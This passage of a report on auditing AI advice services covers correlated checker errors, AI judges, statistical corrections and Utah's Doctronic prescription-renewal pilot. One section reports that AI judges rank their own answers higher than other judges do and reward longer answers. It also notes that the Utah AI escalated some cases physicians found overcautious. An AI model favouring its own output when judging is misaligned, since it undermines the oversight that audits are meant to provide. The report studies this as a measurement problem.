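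He and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies produced more varied labels, but it may not produce more varied errors among the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better reply in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a wider comparison, the strongest models shared about as many errors with other companies' models as Google's models shared with one another.

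Mixing strong and weak models worked better by this measure, because their errors had almost no correlation (0.07). But weak checkers are wrong more often, and each of their errors creates another dispute. The table uses the averages from Hossain and colleagues to show roughly what would happen if a single model checked 1,000 such choices made by a system that is right 92% of the time, so that 80 of them were wrong.

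| Checker | Disputed | System's errors among them | Errors left undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 92% of the time, independent errors | 147 | 74 | 6 |
| Right 92% of the time, errors as correlated as measured | 61 | 31 | 49 |
| Weaker model, right 66% of the time | 348 | 44 | 36 |

The strong checker flags few items for experts to read, and half of them are real errors, but it misses most of the system's mistakes. The weak checker finds more of the mistakes, but experts have to read nearly six times as many items. Both perform far worse than an independent checker would.

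An auditor may be able to predict which models will fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models write by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. After allowing for chance, the pairs that differed most still shared some failures, but about half as much as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the answers meant did not help predict shared failure when used alone. A simpler test is to see which checkers object to answers that the service is known to have got wrong.

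*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows that a second model's disagreement can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. On school maths problems, the answering model was 50 percentage points more accurate on the fifth of answers with the least disagreement than on the fifth with the most. The signal disappeared when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly the same accuracy.

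### Checking against sources

Another reply is to give the checkers a source of information besides their training. A model that can look up the current ISA allowance on the official page can disagree even if every model learned the old figure.

Wang and colleagues tested this on unanimous answers. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, retrieved medical texts, and then had it answer eight more times with those texts provided. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%.

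At the midpoints of both ranges, about 20 of the 100 wrong answers among the 746 unanimous exam answers would change when challenged, along with 28 of the 646 right ones. An expert who read those 48 would find errors in about 42% of them, three times the rate among all unanimous answers. The expert would still miss the other 80 wrong answers, which would not change when challenged.

Sources also have to be correct, current and relevant to the user. Google's AI Overviews appear above search results and still gave the wrong tax rates. If all the checkers retrieve the same outdated page, their errors will be correlated again.

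### What the random sample can and can't catch

Randomly sampling undisputed answers is the only reply that works however alike the models are. If the models in the earlier example shared more misconceptions, and 4% of undisputed answers were wrong instead of 2%, experts would expect to find about 12 errors in their 300 readings instead of six. The estimated error rate would correctly rise from 4.8% to 6.6%, while the list of disputed answers would not show the change.

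Sampling undisputed answers separately by type also helps, because a single error rate for all of them can hide differences in reliability. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested a rule that accepts a triage decision when two models agree and sends the rest to people. On 300 patient messages, agreement was reliable when both models chose self-care but not when both chose urgent review by a clinician.

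The sample still depends on experts recognising errors, and an expert working from memory may have learned the same outdated tax rate as the models.

Rare errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 90,000 undisputed answers contains a critical error. A random sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including any of those 90 answers. Reading 3,000 would raise the chance to 95% but take ten times as much work. Seeded test cases are a better way to look for a danger the auditor already suspects.

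## How much of the reading can AI judges take over?

Few auditors can afford to have experts read 3,000 undisputed answers, but an AI judge can read them cheaply. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge cost 4.6 cents per clinical note, so 3,000 notes would cost about $140. Whether that is money well spent depends on which errors the judge misses and how many correct answers it flags.

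### Setting up a judge

Simply asking an AI judge whether an answer is good leaves it to decide what to check. Splitting the task up usually works better. One way is to have a model break the answer into separate claims, such as "the ISA allowance is £20,000", and check each one. Another is to give the judge a rubric, a list of points that experts want an answer to cover, such as a question about the user's income. An audit of advice needs both methods, because checking claims finds false statements and a rubric can find omissions.

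In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used both to grade AI-written weather reports. The judge scored each report on six criteria. Separately, it extracted the report's claims and decided whether a reference report by the US National Weather Service supported each one, refuted it or did neither.

The judge also needs the same rules and facts about the user as a human reviewer. In GAUGE, a judge that saw the agent's actions behind the scenes accepted fewer failed conversations than one that saw only the dialogue. The reviewing standard needs as much care as the evidence, since changing it altered the scribe audit's results far more than adding reviewers did. If the judge also has to quote the passage it objects to and the source that contradicts it, an expert can check the flag quickly.

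The auditor then tests the judge on a random sample of answers, which experts grade without seeing its verdicts. The overall agreement rate is a poor summary of this test. If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but puts the error rate at zero. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate or understate the error rate by five percentage points. The auditor should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

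### How well judges match experts

Stanford Health Care uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which clinicians edit before sending. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 kinds of error, such as misinterpreting the patient's question. An AI judge assessed 1,570 drafts from October 2024 to January 2025. It first decided whether a draft contained any error, then chose from the list.

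The judge did this twice, once using the patient's message and details from the record, and once also using up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them. A physician checked 100 of the drafts.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts given exactly the same errors as by the physician | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's errors that the judge found | 29% | 58% |
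| Share of the judge's errors that the physician had also found | 23% | 44% |

The first row includes drafts in which neither found anything. Specificity was about 98% in both versions, but that figure overstates how well the judge did because it counts each of the 59 errors that the judge correctly left off a draft.

Even with the past replies, the judge found errors in 36 of the 100 drafts, while the physician found them in 57. The judge flagged problems of clinical reasoning less often than the physician did (36 drafts compared with 54) but problems of communication more often (32 compared with 16).

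The judge's sensitivity on the full set was probably lower than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues deliberately oversampled flagged drafts, so the judge had flagged 36% of the 100 drafts in the sample, compared with 20% of all 1,570. Errors the judge missed are therefore underrepresented in the sample. The study also used only one physician, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

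In the weather-report study, from October 2026, three meteorologists and three AI judges labelled the same 100 claims. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the individual meteorologists at kappas of 0.10, 0.23 and 0.35, while the meteorologists agreed with one another at kappas of 0.21 to 0.31. Agreement was higher between the judges' majority view and the experts' majority view, with a kappa of 0.42.

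Yu and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree among themselves. That is true, but it's a low bar here. Where the experts' own verdicts are this unstable, matching them is weak evidence that a judge is right. (Most of the disagreements were mild. GPT-OSS called a claim supported that an expert called refuted, or the reverse, in at most 8% of cases.)

The three judges also differed greatly in strictness. With +1 for a supported claim and −1 for a refuted one, the same 100 claims averaged 0.05 when GPT-OSS judged them and 0.57 when Google's Gemma 3 did. An auditor who switched from GPT-OSS to Gemma 3 partway through the year could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the service. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a newer version of the same judge can cause the same problem.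 The safest course is to have the new judge regrade some of the old answers.

### Missed omissions

To test whether judges notice missing information, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one fault. They made the faulty copies by removing a fact that came up in the consultation, or by adding or altering something. They tried eight versions of a judge from the GPT family and counted how often each scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

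In these tests, published in August 2026, the judges were right 79% to 94% of the time about added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time about omissions. Telling a judge to also look for missing information didn't solve the problem. In one version, the judge then flagged 40% of incomplete notes, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32% of clean notes, up from 9%.

Their explanation is that a false statement gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, while an omission does not. So they had the judge list the facts from the consultation, then check whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the clean ones, and the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Some of the "missing" facts were still mentioned elsewhere in the note, but even when a fact was entirely absent, the better version caught it only 53% of the time.

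The better version also needed recalibrating for real use. It flagged any note that it scored below 10 out of 10, a rule that would have flagged 44% of the real notes in which the scribe audit had found no error. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the audit could have missed omissions too.

Fox works at Composo, whose judge was among those tested. That judge scored poorly on omissions, at 52%, so the result doesn't look like advertising for the company.

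People may not have the same particular trouble with omissions. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of omissions and of factual errors alike.

Omissions are even harder to find in advice than in consultation notes. A consultation transcript contains the facts that should be in the note, but no document lists everything a benefits adviser should have told a particular claimant. Someone who knows the subject has to write that list, at least for each common type of question. Without it, an AI judge is likely to miss omissions, which made up most of the potentially severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues.

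### Do judges favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (September 2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked a medical search tool. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked that answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by margins ranging from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

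Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, better writing can't by itself explain a model's preference for its own answers. Hiding the names didn't reduce the preference, which was slightly larger when judges couldn't see them (1.24 places) than when they could (1.15 places on the same questions). Judges also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long, so a service might improve its score by padding. Physicians hadn't finished their own review of the answers, so it is unknown whether a model's ranking of itself or the others' ranking of it was more accurate.

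An AI judge can favour its own answers when ranking them and still give them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but its scores for them, out of 5, were 0.75 points lower. In an audit that passes or fails each answer, a judge's general strictness may therefore matter more than its favouritism.

Two other studies found little favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable preference in any of three model families after allowing for human ratings of the same answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. The size of the problem seems to depend on the models and the task. Using a judge from a different company is a simple precaution, though it won't remove errors that different companies' models share.

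### Correcting the flagged rate

If the auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula from medical screening can turn the share of answers it flags into an estimate of the share that are wrong:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the earlier example, where a check flagged 13.5% of answers when 5% were wrong, the formula gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05, the true error rate.

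In practice the auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and small mistakes matter. Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 95%, the estimated error rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If its specificity is 90%, the estimate is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. A five-point mistake about specificity therefore changes the estimate threefold. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it to 70% raises the 9.3% estimate only to 10.8%.

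Estimating the specificity precisely takes a lot of expert time. If experts identify 200 correct answers and the judge passes 190 of them, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 92% to 98%. The corrected error rate could then be from 5.6% to 12.8%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, ask when this is better than having experts estimate the error rate directly from the same number of answers. By their formula, if 5% of answers are wrong, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are each above about 96%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

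The correction also breaks down when a judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured that denominator for Google's Gemma 4 31B as it judged two models' answers to exam questions. It was 0.64 and 0.67 in maths, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. An auditor who measured the judge on one model's biology answers and applied the correction to the other's would get a badly wrong result, and Fiedler found a case in which reusing the figures this way made the better model look worse. A judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which service's answers it is judging, and the auditor should measure them again when the service changes its model.

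### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction skips sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The judge grades all the answers, experts grade a random subset, and the auditor adds the average difference between them to the judge's overall figure. If the judge flags 12% of all answers, and in the subset it flags 11% where experts find 9%, the estimate is

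12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

The experts' judgments alone would give an estimated error rate of 9%. But the judge flagged a smaller share of answers in the subset than overall, which suggests that the subset happened to contain slightly fewer errors than usual, so the estimate is raised to correct for this.

How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual answers. If *a* is the share that only the judge flags, *b* the share that only the experts flag and *n* the number of answers the experts read, the standard error is about

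√([*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²] / *n*),

as long as the judge reads so many answers that chance hardly affects its overall figure. Suppose the judge in the example catches 80% of the errors. Then *a* is 3.8% and *b* is 1.8%, and 600 expert readings give a standard error of 0.96 points, compared with 1.17 for experts alone. If it catches only half of the errors but flags the same share of answers, the standard error rises to 1.35. The auditor would have done better to ignore the judge.

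*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight that runs from 0, which ignores the judge, to 1, which gives the original method. In the example, the estimate then falls between 9% and 10%. The table shows how many expert readings each method needs to be as precise as 600 readings by experts alone.

| Judge's sensitivity | Original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
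| 80% | 410 | 310 |
| 50% | 800 | 510 |
| 11% (flags at random) | 1,320 | 600 |

A poor judge thus saves no expert time, but it doesn't bias the estimate, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. This holds only if the experts' grades are correct and the auditor hasn't adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the answers the experts graded.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference is generally more precise than the screening formula. The formula's one advantage, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that it still works if the service's error rate has changed since the experts graded the answers, provided that the judge treats right and wrong answers as it did before. Prediction-powered inference would need the experts to grade a new random subset.

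Dorner and colleagues found that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the expert readings, no matter how many answers the judge grades. In their 2024 experiments, savings were larger only when the best models of the day judged much weaker ones. An auditor of a leading chatbot will rarely have a much better model to use as the judge.

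### When the judge lacks the same knowledge

AI judges can take over only some of the reading because they may share the errors they are meant to catch. A judge that learned the same outdated tax rates as a chatbot will pass the chatbot's answers, and may fail another chatbot that quotes the new rates.

In the extreme case, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and it is right on 80 of them. Two chatbots also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on those 20 questions the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives them 95 and 85. Real models' correct answers don't overlap so neatly. Still, when Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a set of exam questions, mark ten leading models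 from mid-2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

Expert readings correct the estimate of the overall error rate for this, because the experts will find the errors that the judge missed in the random subset. But they don't help the users who received the same wrong tax rate in the millions of answers that only the judge read.

Letting a judge look things up can help it find more errors. In the study of patient messages, the judge found twice as many of the physician's errors when it could see how clinicians had answered similar messages, but it still missed 42% of them. A judge that learns from past replies will also accept any bad habits in them. Having the source is not always enough either, since the judges of clinical notes had the whole transcript and still overlooked what was missing.

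Another option is to give the judge more computing time. Fox and colleagues tested this on 151 of their pairs. Letting a judge with simple instructions reason at length before answering raised its success on omissions from 57% to 67%, but a judge with carefully written instructions barely improved, from 63.5% to 64.9%. Extra time can help a judge use the facts it has, but the judge still won't know about a tax rate that changed after its training. Taking a vote over repeated answers from the same judge adds little when its errors are correlated, as Yang and colleagues also found.

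The more promising reply is that checking can be easier than answering. A model that would give poor pension advice may still be able to compare a quoted allowance with the official page. How the auditor divides up the task also matters. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge a list of facts and asked for a single score, it was right about omissions 63% of the time, compared with 79% when a judge checked each fact on a similar list separately. If checking is easy enough, the judge can be more accurate than the adviser even when both are the same model, and the limit of half no longer applies.

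Much professional advice can't be checked this way. To decide whether someone with an irregular income was right to claim one benefit instead of another, the judge has to work out the advice for itself, where it is no better placed than the chatbot. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity separately for errors it can look up and errors of judgement, because a judge that reliably catches wrong deadlines and tax rates may still miss errors of judgement.

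## Which audit designs scale?

An audit design scales if its cost per answer falls as traffic grows, while its estimate of the error rate stays unbiased and it still finds rare critical errors. An expert panel that reads the same number of random answers every month easily meets the cost condition, since ten times the traffic means a tenth of the cost per answer. An AI judge that reads everything doesn't. At the 4.6 cents per clinical note that Fox and colleagues reported, judging a million answers would cost $46,000, and ten million would cost $460,000. (The judge can read a fixed random sample instead, which is usually enough for estimating an error rate.)

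| Method | What it measures | Main bias | Delay | Expert time | Access needed | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, random sample | Share of real answers that are wrong | The reviewing standard | Days to weeks | High | The service's logs | Very rare ones, and any the experts overlook |
| Seeded test cases | Performance on chosen questions | Questions unlike those of real users | Hours to weeks | High at first, then lower | An ordinary account | Dangers nobody thought to test |
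| Outcome tracking | What happened to users | Untraced users and other causes | Days to decades | Low to moderate | Logs linked to outside records | Those with no recorded consequence |
| Disagreement sampling | Where errors are concentrated | Overstates the error rate unless weighted | Days | Low per error found | Logs | Those the checkers share |
| AI judge | Share of answers flagged | The judge's own strictness and mistakes | Minutes to hours | Low, after experts have tested it | Logs | Many omissions, and gaps in its own knowledge |

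The table omits user approval because it doesn't measure correctness, though an auditor can treat answers that users object to in writing as disputed. The methods make up for many of one another's weaknesses, but all of them are poor at detecting critical errors that are both rare and unforeseen.

### Common errors and rare ones

Measuring a common error rate is cheap at any scale. If about 5% of answers are wrong and the auditor wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, the number of random answers to read is

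1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

At five minutes each, that is about 150 hours of reading, and as noted earlier, the amount of traffic makes almost no difference.

Critical errors are much harder, because the auditor usually wants to show that they almost never happen. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of

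1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Ruling out a critical error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reviews with no critical errors. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 16 or 17 experts. If the experts find one critical error, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of reviews, and they would need about 47,000 reviews to reach the same conclusion.

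These figures assume that reviewers never miss a critical error. If they caught only one in five, as the first readers did in Cecil and Freedman's study, 30,000 clean reviews would rule out only a rate above 1 in 2,000. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of answers, someone has to check 300 flags before calling the sample clean.

A bound on the error rate may not satisfy a regulator who cares about the number of people harmed. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service giving a million answers a month makes 100 critical errors, and one giving 100 million makes 10,000. To rule out more than 100 critical errors a month at a service of any size, experts would have to read 3% of all its answers, so the audit cost per answer would no longer fall as the service grows.

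### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Auditors can limit the damage from rare errors by starting with full human review and relaxing it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

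A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Originally, 192 drugs were eligible for renewal, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

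The official terms, signed in October 2025, are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

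An AI judge also reviews every patient interaction. The terms list measures such as the rate of agreement between the AI and physicians, but set no numerical pass mark. Phase three adds a patient satisfaction score, which would be weak evidence of whether a renewal was right.

The state has since tightened phase one. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one patient per drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

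Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed terms require physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' cases. Checking 10% would mean about 100 reviews, and even if none found a serious error, they would only rule out a serious error rate above 3%.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining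 28% of cases to a physician, who considered it overcautious in 31% of them.

A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is biased upward, because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physicians would probably have doubted some of the 91% of renewals that the first had not doubted.

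When escalations are included, the AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of cases. The kappa is about 0.61 if physicians would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the AI had escalated needlessly. That is higher than the agreement between physicians in HealthBench, but the Utah physicians reviewed the AI's decisions without first making their own. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. As with the weather reports, this standard is easy to meet if the clinicians often disagreed.

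The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that pharmacy records don't reliably contain, including recent blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital notes. A hospital doctor may have stopped a drug that those records still list as active. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI and the reviewing physician could both approve the renewal, and the audit would record their shared mistake as agreement.

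The office considered requiring access to patients' health records, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and let them decline both. Ordinary renewals often rely on incomplete records too, and requiring them could exclude people without a regular doctor, an estimated 22% of Utah's adults. This is a reasonable argument about access to care, but reviewers will be unable to detect some errors unless they obtain the missing records for at least a sample of patients.

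About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they attacked the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

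The lack of incidents is weak evidence about how the AI would perform on its own, because a physician had authorised every prescription. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Even if all 250 cases in a medication group contained no serious error, they would only rule out an error rate above 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in one renewal in 200 would get through 250 cases without one about 29% of the time. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower the 1.2% limit to 0.24%, or about 1 in 400.

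### Gates for later pilots

Utah's later pilots must meet numerical thresholds. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state also allows some systems to recommend new treatment, such as creams for mild acne. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription these systems recommend. To advance, a system must reach at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases without missing any "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should halt the process.

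Doctronic's 91% would fail all of these gates, while its 97% would meet the 95% requirement but not Legion's. (The tasks differ, so this isn't a comparison of the products.) A gate therefore has to specify whose disagreement counts. It also needs a separate rule for critical errors, because a system that agrees with physicians on 98.4% of 250 requests can still make four dangerous mistakes. The rule against missed hard stops catches some critical errors, but it covers only dangers that somebody has already listed.

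Phase three reviews a fixed percentage of cases, which doesn't scale. If the system handled 500 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 25 cases, and finding no errors in them would only rule out an error rate above 11%. At a million renewals a month, the sample would be 50,000 cases, which would take nearly 4,200 hours to review at five minutes each. A fixed number of reviews would work better at both volumes, with more reviews for groups of medicines where mistakes are dangerous.

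### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected to treating renewal as a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

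The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection for phase one but not for phase three, when most patients would get their medicine without a physician looking at the case. Incident reports are also likely to miss the kind of harm in the board's example, since a patient on an outdated drug may never notice anything wrong.

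Some risk may be justified. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and easier renewals might prevent some of them. But the pilot has to measure whether patients take their medicines more reliably, which an agreement rate doesn't do.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford was also concerned that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injured patients, and that companies may change an AI system after approval without the same scrutiny. The office has since proposed removing a malpractice waiver from Doctronic's terms of service. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the programme has added three pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without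 human review.

### A design for a million answers a month

Most consumer chatbots already have too many users to start with full review. Suppose a service gives a million answers a month on health, tax and benefits, and its auditor can pay experts for 450 hours of reading. Two experts read each audited answer separately. Their combined time is 10 minutes for most answers and 20 minutes for those on high-stakes topics such as drug doses and appeal deadlines.

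Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing up the readings. The number to take from each group should be proportional to

*N* × *σ* / √*c*,

where *N* is the number of answers in the group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the verdicts and *c* is the cost of reading one answer. If a share *p* of the group is wrong, *σ* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The rule takes more readings from groups that are large, cheap to read or full of both right and wrong answers. The auditor has to guess the error rates at first and can update them each month.

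| Group | Answers | Share wrong | Minutes each | Readings under the rule | Readings if high-stakes errors count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes topics | 100,000 | 6% | 20 | 245 | 710 |
| Disputed answers on other topics | 80,000 | 30% | 10 | 535 | 310 |
| Everything else | 820,000 | 2% | 10 | 1,675 | 970 |

The unmodified rule takes the fewest readings from the high-stakes group, because it is designed only to make the overall error rate precise and counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong postcode. The last column multiplies *σ* by five for that group. This narrows the 95% interval for the high-stakes error rate from 6% ± 3.0 points to 6% ± 1.7 points, but widens the interval for the overall rate from 4.6% ± 0.7 points to 4.6% ± 0.8 points. The factor of five is a judgement about harm, and the auditor should publish it.

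To get these readings, the auditor first draws 1,180 answers at random from all traffic. On average, these include 118 high-stakes answers, 94 disputed ones and 968 others. The auditor then adds another 592 high-stakes answers and 216 disputed ones, also chosen at random, and weights each group by its share of traffic.

The core should keep the same size and selection method every month. A new version of an AI judge could change which answers count as disputed, but it wouldn't change how the auditor picks the core. The core also provides the expert verdicts on randomly chosen answers that prediction-powered inference needs to correct for the judges' errors.

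Two AI judges from different companies read 100,000 randomly chosen answers, including the core, and the auditor takes the extra disputed answers from those on which the judges disagree. At the price quoted earlier, this costs about $9,200.

Auditors can use seeded test cases to check for dangers that are too rare for the core. Suppose one answer in 5,000, or 200 a month, goes to somebody describing a particular emergency. If the service passes 300 different test cases about that emergency, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 1%, or about two dangerous answers a month. Those two would be one in 500,000 of all answers, and to rule out a higher rate by random sampling, the auditor would have to review 1.5 million answers without finding a failure.

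The calculation is valid only if the test cases resemble what real users write and the auditor knows how common the emergency is. When a classifier can find most of the 200 real conversations, experts should read those as well, much as the psychologists did for Ash. That would take about 67 hours, so it would have to replace some of the other high-stakes readings.

The whole monthly budget might look like this:

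| Part | Amount | Expert hours | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random core | 1,180 answers | 216 | Yes, in the T-Tech trial and the Ash audit |
| Extra high-stakes answers | 592 answers | 197 | Utah's review by medication group is similar |
| Extra disputed answers | 216 answers | 36 | Yes, in the Ash audit |
| Settling readers' disagreements | About 450 answers | 75 | Yes, in the Ash audit |
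| Seeded test cases | 300 cases on one danger | 50 | Yes, though usually with fewer cases per danger |
| AI judges | 100,000 answers | None | Judging, yes; the correction is mainly a research method |
| Outcomes for users who consent | 1,000 users | 25 | In the Penda studies, for a tool that advised clinicians |
| Total | | About 600 | The full combination is a proposal |

If experts differ about as often as HealthBench's physicians did, a third expert would have 450 disagreements to settle, at an assumed 10 minutes each. Ten minutes is also little time to write a test case, unless the auditor can adapt real conversations. The auditor would cover a different danger each month and keep the old cases for later use.

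To track outcomes, trained staff contact the users and ask about events such as a hospital visit or a rejected claim. The experts then read the conversations that preceded the bad events. The Penda trial showed that a thousand users are far too few to detect a small change in harm, but the follow-up may reveal mistakes that every reader missed.

At an assumed $100 an hour, experts would cost about $60,000 a month. Adding the AI judges brings the total to roughly 7 cents per answer, excluding the cost of contacting users. At ten million answers a month, the same audit would cost 0.7 cents per answer and estimate the error rate just as precisely.

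This design would be less good at bounding the number of critical errors. If the core contains none, the upper bound on the critical error rate is 3/1,180, or 0.25%, which allows 2,500 critical errors a month at a million answers a month and 25,000 at ten million. A year of cores with no critical errors would lower the bound to about 0.02%, but only if the service stayed the same all year.

### When to audit again

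Companies change their services often, and a change can make the old evidence irrelevant. Most of the following triggers are proposals, but Utah already uses one in its newer pilots, where a severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model | Rerun all seeded cases before release, start a new core and test the AI judges again |
| New standing instructions to the model (its system prompt) | Rerun all seeded cases, and start a new core if the answers change noticeably |
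| New or updated sources | Rerun the cases on the affected topics |
| A change in the law or professional guidance | Correct the answer key, then rerun the affected cases |
| A new version of an AI judge | Have it grade some old answers before comparing months |
| A severe incident | Search the logs for similar conversations and have experts read them |
| A clear rise in errors, disputes or repeat contact | Have experts read extra answers to find the cause |

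A change in the law, such as the new capital gains tax rates, is easy to overlook because the service itself hasn't changed.

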